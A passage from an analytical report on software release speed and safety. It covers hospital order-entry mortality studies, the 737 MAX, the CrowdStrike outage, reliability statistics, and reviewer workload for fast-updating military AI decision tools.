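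Seattle's children's hospital installed the same system about a year later. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) examined 2,533 admissions to the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before the change and the 13 months after it. The death rate fell from 4.22 to 3.46 per cent. The standardised mortality ratio, which divides actual deaths by the number expected given how ill the patients were, fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Neither fall was statistically significant.

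The Seattle results are less reassuring about children transferred from other hospitals, the group that did badly in Pittsburgh. Seattle had only 284 such patients, and their death rate fell from 9.6 to 6.29 per cent. Those percentages fit 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. With so few deaths, a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 3. The Seattle figures are therefore evidence against a rise as large as Pittsburgh's 3.8 points, but they don't rule out a slightly smaller one.

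At Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues compared 80,063 discharges before the new system was introduced in November 2007 with 17,432 in the 18 months afterwards. After adjustment, the hospital's monthly death rate was 20 per cent lower with the system, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.8 to 40 per cent, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one.

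| Hospital | Patients studied | Deaths before | Deaths after | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% | Adjusted odds ratio 3.28 (1.94 to 5.55) |
| Seattle | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 4.22% | 3.46% | Not significant |
| Stanford | 97,495 discharges, whole hospital | 1.008% (monthly average) | 0.716% (monthly average) | Adjusted fall of 20% (0.8% to 40%) |

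### Why the three studies cannot isolate speed

Stanford, like Pittsburgh, changed over quickly. Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010) calls Stanford's rollout "big-bang", and Longhurst described it as a "two-phase big bang", according to Health Imaging's *HIMSS*. The difference was in how the hospitals prepared. Stanford's staff spent 18 months planning and redesigning their routines, and they ran the software alongside the paper process before it went live. They also kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months, because they could not register those babies in the system fast enough.

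Del Beccaro and colleagues describe how Seattle's hospital leaders also met with Pittsburgh's before their own rollout to work out what had gone wrong there. Seattle then used standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking to each other in person. According to Morgan's *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), Pittsburgh had trained its clinicians three months before the system arrived, which gave them time to forget what they had learned.

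These accounts suggest that a quick changeover is less dangerous than a badly prepared one, but they don't prove it, because the hospitals also differed in their patients, staff and drug rules. Seven experts in *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates* (2006, published online in 2018) called the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable".

Each study also has a problem of its own. The change in a hospital's death rate is roughly a sum:

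change in deaths = effect of the software + effect of moving the drugs + effect of new rules + effect of unfamiliarity + effect of the season + long-term trend

A before-and-after study measures the total on the left of the equation but cannot show how much each term on the right contributed. In Pittsburgh the first four terms changed within days of each other. The season also differed, because the earlier period covered a full year and the later one ran roughly from November to March. More than 40 per cent of the children had airway conditions, and chest infections are more common in winter. Adjusting for each child's condition removes only the part of the seasonal effect that the recorded measures capture.

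Stanford's fall in deaths is hard to attribute to the software, mainly because of an earlier trend. Deaths had already fallen after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005, and the baseline was nearly seven years of earlier results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*. Most of the baseline came before those teams existed, so the later period would have looked better even if the software had done nothing. Stanford Medicine (2010) acknowledged that other patient care initiatives may have contributed to the fall.

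Some evidence from other hospitals supports the emphasis on preparation. The review *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* found that none of three studies reporting harm from electronic prescribing described involving staff in the design, although the hospitals may have consulted staff without reporting it. Longhurst pointed to a simulation in 62 American hospitals, in which the software caught only half of the flawed orders that would have killed a patient. Doctors and pharmacists therefore still had to check orders themselves. The six best hospitals used products from six different vendors, some of which also supplied the worst performers. Longhurst called this proof that the problem lay in how hospitals set up the software. A pattern at the top and bottom of one ranking falls short of proof, but it does make it hard to blame any single product.

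The Pittsburgh hospital converted every ward within six days, so it could not compare wards using the new system with wards still on paper, however much each cause contributed to the rise in deaths. If half the wards had stayed on paper for the winter, their death rates would have shown how much of the rise came from the season. A fast rollout can therefore make its own effects harder to measure, and adjusting for confounders afterwards can only partly solve this problem.

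### The late change to the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what an airliner's software did. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, a few months after Airbus began offering a more fuel-efficient rival. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

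Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. Engineers dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. After these changes, one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS, and MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

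This change received little reassessment. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents describing it. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds and use an existing procedure to stop it. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other cockpit warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

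Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In the same month that Boeing extended it, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing was under financial pressure as well as time pressure, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Any sign that the aircraft behaved differently could therefore cost Boeing money.

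The MAX took nearly six years to go from launch to its first passenger flight, but it is relevant to fast rollouts because the last substantial change to MCAS skipped a step that the first version had gone through. In both the patch to Patriot's clock software and the MCAS extension, engineers altered one part of a system whose safety depended on assumptions made about the earlier version.

Boeing knowingly left a second fault in place. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the repair for a software update in 2020. It told the FAA only after the first crash.

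On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew identify the problem, and they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. They landed safely but left important details out of the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

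Investigators quickly found the connection with the angle sensor. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. The order did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later and began work on new software while the aircraft stayed in service.

In early December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal accidents over its life, killing roughly 2,900 people. They assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds.

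The same figures help to explain why the FAA was willing to wait. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean one for about every 9,600 aircraft-years. Around 300 aircraft were in service over the following winter, and they flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes. The estimate therefore implied a risk of just over 1 per cent of another crash in that time. But the entire fleet had flown only about 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. Although one accident is a poor basis for calculating a rate, it should have cast doubt on an estimate that made such accidents so rare and depended so heavily on how pilots would react.

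An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the tail motor, as the FAA's order directed, but could not move the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the crew made matters worse by leaving the engines at high power, which increased the aircraft's speed and made the tail harder to move. That criticism is reasonable, but it undermines the FAA's assumption, because a safeguard that needs an exact response within seconds will sometimes fail.

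The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after many other regulators had done so, and lifted the ban on 18 November 2020. Detecting the fault took about ten days from the flight on 28 October 2018, but correcting it took about two years, and the second crash came four months into that period. Better monitoring would have added little by December 2018, because Boeing and the FAA knew what was wrong and chose to rely on pilots until the new software was ready.

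### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, recognised much more easily that something was wrong. Its Falcon program watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the program, which it tests extensively, and more often sends out small files that describe the latest methods of attack. These files change what the program looks for without changing its code, so the company can react quickly to new threats.

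CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the failure to a mismatch introduced in February 2024. A new part of Falcon compared activity on the computer with patterns supplied in one of these files. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every pattern for the twenty-first field was a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program did not need to read the field.

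CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also missed the mismatch because they all had a wildcard in the last field. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each new file before release, but it relied on the definition with 21 fields and so expected a value that did not exist. The early files also worked on customers' machines, which made the engineers more confident in the feature even though nobody had really tested its last field.

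On 19 July a new file required a specific value in the twenty-first field. Falcon tried to read that field, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows. Because the kernel component loads early during start-up, many computers crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines were caught in these loops. Linux and Mac computers were unaffected because they do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

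CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file, but it could not repair those that were crashing before they could download a correction. On many of them, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 per cent by 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent is close to a full recovery.

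The underlying mismatch lasted even longer. On 25 July, CrowdStrike added a check to stop the program from reading beyond the last field, and it planned to make the corrected program generally available by 9 August. In the meantime, it blocked any new file that used the twenty-first field for anything except a wildcard.

Hospitals and airlines ran Falcon, which is not itself a safety-critical system, on computers that people's safety or travel depended on. Tully and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759 during the outage. At least 239 of the services that failed directly supported patient care, such as access to health records and fetal monitoring. Most came back within six hours. CrowdStrike rejected the study because the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals.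 The scan also could not show whether any patient was harmed.

After a faulty CrowdStrike update, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most US rivals hit by the same update recovered much sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's systems and its response. Whoever is right, the length of an outage depends partly on how well the user can restart its systems, which the company sending the update cannot control.

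CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its online Windows customers at once. Afterwards it introduced staged release, in which a new file goes first to test machines and then to larger and larger groups, with a pause after each step to check for crashes, false alarms or slow performance. It also gave customers more control over when and where these files arrive. If the first group had held 1 per cent of the machines that eventually failed, and the company had stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. A pause of an hour or so would have only slightly reduced protection against new attacks. The case for staging is unusually strong here because the crashes followed so soon after delivery, and more general evidence is needed to judge its value for other faults.

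CrowdStrike, the company responsible, wrote the root-cause analysis, which does not explain why it had not released these files in stages before. However, the technical account is specific, and the published memory record contains 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one, which supports the explanation.

### Visible and hidden failures

It is obvious when a computer stops working, and when millions stop within an hour, the timing suggests a shared cause. The MAX crashes were just as visible, but investigators needed flight recorder data to connect the first one with MCAS. An earlier warning came the night before the first crash, on a flight that landed safely, but the crew's incomplete log entry helped to hide it.

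At Pittsburgh there was no single event to investigate. Some of the transferred children would have died under any system, and no individual death would show that a slow order had caused it. Someone had to count the deaths to see that their number was unusual. Han and colleagues published their result in December 2005, more than three years after the rollout, although people at the hospital may have suspected a problem well before then.

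Counting deaths each month could have alerted the hospital much sooner. At the old death rate, it would have expected about three deaths a month among the transferred children. After the change, the average was seven. If deaths occur independently, a month with seven or more would happen by chance about once in 27 months at the old rate, so one such month would have been weak evidence of a problem. Two months with a total of 14 or more would happen by chance about once in 230 two-month periods. By the end of the year, a clerk keeping a monthly tally might therefore have had good reason to call for an investigation.

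That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital already knew which group to watch. If a hospital tracked 50 groups of patients, an average of nearly two groups a month would have seven deaths, or an equally unlikely number, by chance alone. The hospital would need a stricter threshold, and so more deaths, before it could tell a real problem from a false alarm.

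## Does releasing software faster find its faults sooner?

A monthly count of deaths can expose a harmful system only after the system has harmed enough people to change the count. It would be far better to find the fault in testing, but testers can include only the conditions they think of. The main reason to expect early release to find faults sooner is that real use includes the conditions testers missed. Small releases should also make faults easier to trace, because engineers might have ten changes from the past week to check instead of a thousand from the past year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, claimed after its first six-week release that small, frequent releases improve quality.

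Someone could accept all of this and still oppose fast release for safety-critical systems, because it moves the discovery of faults from the test range to places where a failure can kill. Each update also replaces a version that people have tested and used with one that they have not, so the earlier evidence becomes less relevant. Probability theory shows which quantities matter most in this dispute, but it cannot settle it.

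### What a clean record proves

Suppose a program has handled n cases without a failure, and each case has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a program handles n cases without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 3/n of cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000 cases. It holds only for cases like those tested, so a clean record over desert gives no bound for a city. It also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, 3,000 cases without a noticed failure give an upper bound of one in 100 on the true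 rate.

For the most critical software, the number of cases needed is impractically large. Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

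In practice, engineers repair faults as they find them, and the program improves. Butler and Finelli asked whether this trend could substitute for the missing tests. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. This counts against the idea that quick cycles of release and repair will eventually remove the faults, because after the common ones are fixed, the remaining faults are so rare that hardly anyone encounters them.

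*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion after also considering good engineering practice and backup systems as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such software could go into service only with limited confidence that it was safe enough, or not at all, or that society could openly accept a higher risk at the start of a system's life. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they judged that this conclusion still held 20 years later, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the oracle, which decides if each output is right, can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system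 and on how much testing its owners can afford.

AI decision tools do not have to meet an aircraft's standard. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes 30,000 cases without a failure, which is feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could be tested to even the one-in-a-billion standard in only about 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they warned that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. For a tool that recommends targets, checking the answers is likely to take much longer than running the tests.

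### How long a fault stays hidden

Once software is in use, its failures reveal a fault only if someone recognises them as failures:

recognised failures per day = uses per day × chance of failure per use × chance of recognition

Suppose a tool is used 1,000 times a day and has a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 uses. If people recognise one in ten of those failures, they will recognise an average of 0.01 a day (1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10). The chance that they recognise at least one in T days is 1 − e^(−0.01T), which is 26 per cent for a version in use for 30 days and 83 per cent for one in use for 180 days. These percentages depend heavily on the share of failures that people recognise.

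| Share of failures recognised | Average wait for the first recognised failure | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 180 days | Average number of failures by then unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 days | 95% | Almost 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 days | 26% | 83% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 days | 3% | 16% | 99 |

The last column shows the number of failures before the first recognised one, however long that takes. When people recognise one failure in ten, the first failure comes after ten days on average and the first recognised one after 100, so the detection lag averages 90 days.

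Releasing the tool to more people, so that use rises from 1,000 to 10,000 times a day, cuts the average wait for a recognised failure from 100 days to ten. But an average of nine failures still go unrecognised first, because failures also occur ten times as often. Better recognition reduces both the wait and the number of failures missed. The assumed 1,000 uses a day may be too high for a targeting tool. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Operation Epic Fury, although a tool may produce several outputs for each target.

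The effect of frequent updates depends on whether the fault remains in the software from one version to the next. If it is in code that nobody changes, six 30-day versions give the same 83 per cent chance of recognition as one 180-day version, provided that somebody collects the reports from all six. A fault that is present in only one 30-day version causes three failures on average, but there is a 74 per cent chance that nobody ever recognises it. If each of the six versions introduced a new fault of this kind, four or five of the faults would go unrecognised, and the developers would learn nothing from them.

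These figures make discovery look easier than it is, because they assume that a single recognised failure is enough to identify the fault. No single death at Pittsburgh could have identified the fault there.

### What carries over from one version to the next

Some knowledge about software remains useful after an update. Engineers keep their test cases and their list of known faults, and an unchanged function will usually work as before if everything it depends on is also unchanged. They can easily misjudge that condition, as the developers of Patriot's clock routine and the F-35's software releases discovered. The overall failure rate from before the update is a much less reliable guide to how the new version will perform, because one serious new fault can outweigh years of good results.

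Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much an assessor can conclude about a new version from the record of the old one. Their method starts from the assessor's confidence, c, that the new version is no worse. If the old version fails with a known probability p, the expected failure rate of the new one could be as high as

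1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 uses, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The formula then gives about one failure in 100 uses, a hundred times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 per cent of doubt, because the formula treats any worse version as failing on every use. A morning's testing would rule out a version that bad, but the calculation still shows why a long good record on the old version cannot make up for a small doubt about the update.

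Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly better. This happens when the assessor carries over every belief about the old version and then adds the results of clean tests on the new one. For example, suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in ten uses. A program that fails once in ten uses would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so a new version that passes them looks perfect. But the update may have repaired the fault only partly, making it harder to find. If the update cut the failure rate from one in ten to one in 1,000, a faulty program would pass all 1,000 tests 37 per cent of the time, which leaves a 27 per cent chance that the new version is still faulty.

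*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case reasoning to the chance that software will keep running without failure. Such methods limit what an assessor may claim, but they still require data on the new version, and frequent updates leave little time to collect them.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

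Until March 2011, major versions of Firefox came out about a year apart. Mozilla then began releasing one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) compared crash and bug reports for versions released in 2010 and 2011, before and after the change.

| Measure | Slow releases | Rapid releases |
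|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug reported after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of bugs reported after release that developers fixed | At least half in almost every version | Less than half in every version |

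The drop in the median from 16 days to six may partly reflect which bugs were counted. The figure covers only bugs that developers fixed, and one of Mozilla's quality engineers told the researchers that harder bugs now "get pushed out to later releases". If those bugs are left out of the calculation, the median falls even if nobody works any faster.

*The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied the delay between completing a change to Firefox and releasing it, and concluded that rapid releases may not deliver completed work to users any sooner. Mozilla gave priority to the backlog under the slow cycle, but under the rapid cycle it favoured work completed during the current six weeks, so older fixes could be left waiting. Findings on repair times also conflict. Khomh and colleagues cite a comparison in which developers fixed bugs faster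 in slow-release Firefox than in rapid-release Chrome, though the difference was not statistically significant. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2013) described the conflicting findings as worrying.

All of these results concern fixing faults that somebody had already reported. The closest evidence on detection comes from the test versions, for which people reported an average of 10.7 bugs a day under rapid release, up from 2.6. The medians were almost the same, at 1.8 and 1.6, so a few very busy versions probably account for most of the increase. A Mozilla engineer suggested that more people might simply have been trying the test versions.

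Mozilla also changed in other ways at about the same time. The average number of active developers per month rose from 145 to 227, and the company started projects to reduce memory use and crashes. One engineer attributed the shorter running time before a crash mainly to changes in Firefox 4, the last version of the slow cycle. The difference between the two cycles was also smaller than it sounds, because Mozilla had released minor versions about every four weeks during the slow cycle.

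Even a perfect comparison would apply only loosely to weapons, because Mozilla still ran trials under rapid release. A new version comes out every six weeks, but volunteers have already used it for at least 18 weeks. Each version spends six weeks in each of three test channels, with about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before it goes to more than 100 million people.

Firefox also sends Mozilla an automatic report when it crashes. If 100 million people open the browser once a day, a fault that crashes one session in 10 million will produce about ten reports on the first day. A targeting or prescribing program is used far less often, and its most dangerous errors do not make it crash. The people those errors could kill have not volunteered to test it. Firefox is decent evidence that a well-organised company can release often without producing more visible bugs, but very weak evidence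 about errors such as wrong targets or doses.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are a closer comparison, since their errors can hurt people and regulators keep records of recalls. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or 4.8 per cent. The median recall came 1.2 years after authorisation, and the middle half of recalls came between 0.7 and 2.9 years after it. A unit that changed its AI model every 30 days would be on its fifteenth version after 1.2 years.

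That figure is only a rough guide to detection lag. It overstates the lag by starting from the authorisation rather than the first harm, but it also leaves out every fault that nobody has yet recognised, which makes the lag look too short.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies were more likely to recall devices that lacked clinical validation, meaning evidence of how well a device performs on patients or their data. *PROACTIVE-AI*, which builds on the same data to predict recalls, reports that they were, and that devices without reported validation had significantly more recalls each and larger ones. In the *PROACTIVE-AI* model, the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor of a recall. The paper presents this as agreement between two independent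 methods, but both use the same dataset, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also lists missing information on clinical studies among the factors most strongly linked to recalls.

We would expect these results if skipped tests leave faults for patients and doctors to find, but they don't prove it, because a company that skips validation may also have been careless in design. Lee and colleagues also found more recalls at publicly traded companies, which may sell more devices or monitor them more closely. Only recognised faults lead to recalls, so good monitoring can make a device look worse. The connection with speed is also indirect, because leaving out a clinical study is one way to reach the market sooner, but a slow company can leave it out too.

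US rules often allow the omission. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of devices, each relying on the one before. Littlewood and colleagues treat the 510(k) rule as an informal claim that the new system is no worse than the old. By their formula, even complete confidence in that claim guarantees only that the new device fails no more often than the old one, which is of little use if nobody has measured the old device's failure rate.

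### Why AI models are a harder case

An update to ordinary software usually leaves most of the code unchanged, but a new AI model can replace everything at once. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't tell from them what has changed or test only the affected parts. The argument that small changes are easier to trace therefore gives little support for replacing models often, as the Pentagon's 30-day target would allow.

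A better argument for changing models often is that a new model that makes half as many errors as the old one prevents harm whether or not anybody traces a fault. But its users could hardly tell from a month's experience that it was better. In 30,000 uses that month, they would expect three failures from a model that fails once in 10,000 uses and 1.5 from one that fails half as often. If they recognised one failure in ten, they would most likely notice none from either.

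An AI system's behaviour can also change when nobody has installed new software. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work. An agent with a memory changes slightly from one week to the next, so test results can go out of date between versions. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as the assumption that a system's behaviour is repeatable. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

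Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence can come only from real use, which makes the decision to field an agent "a continuing act". They want officials to define when test evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They think testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent is reliable within a bounded mission. They analysed methods and did not test an agent, so they cannot say how quickly test evidence expires.

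The most troublesome feature of these models may be that their wrong outputs look normal, which makes failures harder to recognise. A false summary of an intelligence report can be as fluent as a true one, and a mistaken target can appear on the map with the same symbol as a real one. If people recognise only one failure in 100, the fault in the 1,000-use example has a 97 per cent chance of going unrecognised in a version fielded for 30 days.

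### Staged release, parallel running, rollback and continuous testing

Developers can release software in stages to try to keep the benefits of real use while exposing fewer people to failures. Mozilla does this with its test channels, and CrowdStrike adopted the method after its faulty update. Staged release works very well against crashes that appear immediately, like those the CrowdStrike update caused.

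Staging gives almost no protection against a rare, hidden fault. In the running example, sending 1 per cent of uses through the new version gives it ten uses a day. If one use in 10,000 fails and one failure in ten is recognised, the first recognised failure will take an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A 30-day stage therefore has a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The first users must also work under the conditions the software has to handle, because a month at a quiet headquarters may not expose faults that appear in a war.

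Parallel running is better suited to hidden faults. Both versions receive the same cases, but people act only on the old version's output, and reviewers examine the cases where the two disagree. If the old version is right whenever the new one is wrong, and reviewers can always tell which output is right, they will recognise every failure. In the same example, the chance of finding the fault within 30 days rises from 26 to 95 per cent. However, parallel running gives reviewers more work. If the versions disagree on 2 per cent of 1,000 cases a day, reviewers have 20 disagreements to resolve each day.

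Reviewers who compare two versions of a program will miss any error that both make. Butler and Finelli criticised designers of backup systems for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, since experiments had cast doubt on this and testing could not establish it for very reliable software. Two AI models trained on similar data may also share mistakes. Little field evidence counters this concern. Stanford's children's hospital ran its drug-order software alongside paper before going live and saw no rise in deaths, but it also made many other preparations. Parallel running also cannot show how people will behave once they rely on the new version.

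Rollback, a return to the previous version, shortens only the correction lag. In the running example, the software fails every ten days, and on average nine failures go unrecognised before rollback can help. Cutting the correction lag from 15 days to one would then prevent one or two later failures. Rollback is far more valuable when failures are frequent and obvious, but even then it can come too late for some users, as it did for many of CrowdStrike's customers.

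A quick rollback also needs a working older version. Mozilla maintained an extended support release for organisations that wanted to change less often. A military unit that has dropped several older programs in favour of Maven may have nothing comparable. With an agent, operators would have to restore its memory as well as the model, or they would get an untested combination. A successful rollback also lets operators rely on the old version's track record again, as long as conditions have not changed.

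In continuous testing, testers run a standing set of cases on every new version and at intervals between versions. This suits AI models because it does not assume that anything carries over from the previous version. A clean result on 3,000 cases again bounds the failure rate at one in 1,000 for cases of that kind. But somebody has to establish the right answers. Developers who see the same cases repeatedly may also tune the model to them, so testers need to keep some cases secret and replace them over time.

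*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the US military lacks standard, enforceable safety tests for AI, especially for open-ended uses. It recommends testing models before purchase and throughout their service, building on a pilot that the military began with the company Scale AI in February 2024. It acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how often to retest a model in service. The memo offers no evidence that retesting reduces failures.

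The F-35 provides some evidence. Its operational testers found broken functions before the squadrons did, but they waited many months for software stable enough to test. A 30-day target leaves time for such testing only if the test cases and their correct answers are ready before the model arrives.

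## How much time does an AI decision tool leave for review?

If testers cannot finish before a new version arrives, the people who use it have to catch more of its mistakes themselves. Their chance of doing so depends partly on how long they can look at each output. On average, that is

review time = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ outputs

Twenty people on duty around the clock supply 28,800 person-minutes a day (20 × 1,440). If they have to check 1,000 targets that day, they have 28.8 person-minutes for each. If a tool sends them 1,000 recommendations an hour, they have 1.2 person-minutes for each, or 72 seconds of one person's time.

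The team size of 20 comes from a series of US Army exercises. The rate of 1,000 targets a day comes from the war with Iran, and 1,000 an hour is a goal of Army leaders. Nobody has reported a team of 20 reviewing targets at either rate, so these results are illustrative and do not describe an actual campaign.

If a proper check takes a known time, a related formula gives the share of their time that reviewers need for checking:

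workload = arrival rate × minutes per review ÷ reviewers

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and 20 reviewers are on duty. At a thousand targets a day, or about 0.69 a minute, they spend about a third of their time checking, which is a workload of 0.35. At a thousand an hour, or 16.7 a minute, the workload rises to 8.3, and keeping up would take 167 reviewers. Whenever the workload is above 1, a backlog grows until somebody adds reviewers, shortens the checks or lets outputs through unchecked.

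Trouble starts well below 1, because outputs arrive in bursts. If one reviewer receives outputs at random times, and the checks vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

wait = minutes per review × workload ÷ (1 − workload)

With ten-minute checks, the average wait is 10 minutes at a workload of 0.5 and 90 minutes at 0.9. A team that shares one queue waits less, but its delays also rise steeply as the workload approaches 1. A missile launcher may drive away within 90 minutes, so reviewers have a reason to cut checks short even when they have enough time on average.

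### How a new version changes the workload

Neither formula includes the update interval, but a new version can change the numbers that go into both.

Suppose 20 reviewers each take ten minutes to check an output. Together they can check 120 an hour, so if they receive 100 an hour, their workload is 0.83. A new version then detects more objects and sends them 150 an hour, which raises their workload to 1.25. The backlog grows by 30 outputs an hour unless they cut each check to eight minutes. But they may need more than ten minutes, because they don't yet know what mistakes the new version tends to make.

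On a slower schedule, the unit could have measured the new output rate in a trial, then found and trained ten more reviewers before the switch. If that takes 90 days and a new version arrives every 30 days, three more versions will have arrived by the time the extra reviewers start work. A new version can also help reviewers, for instance by sending them fewer false detections.

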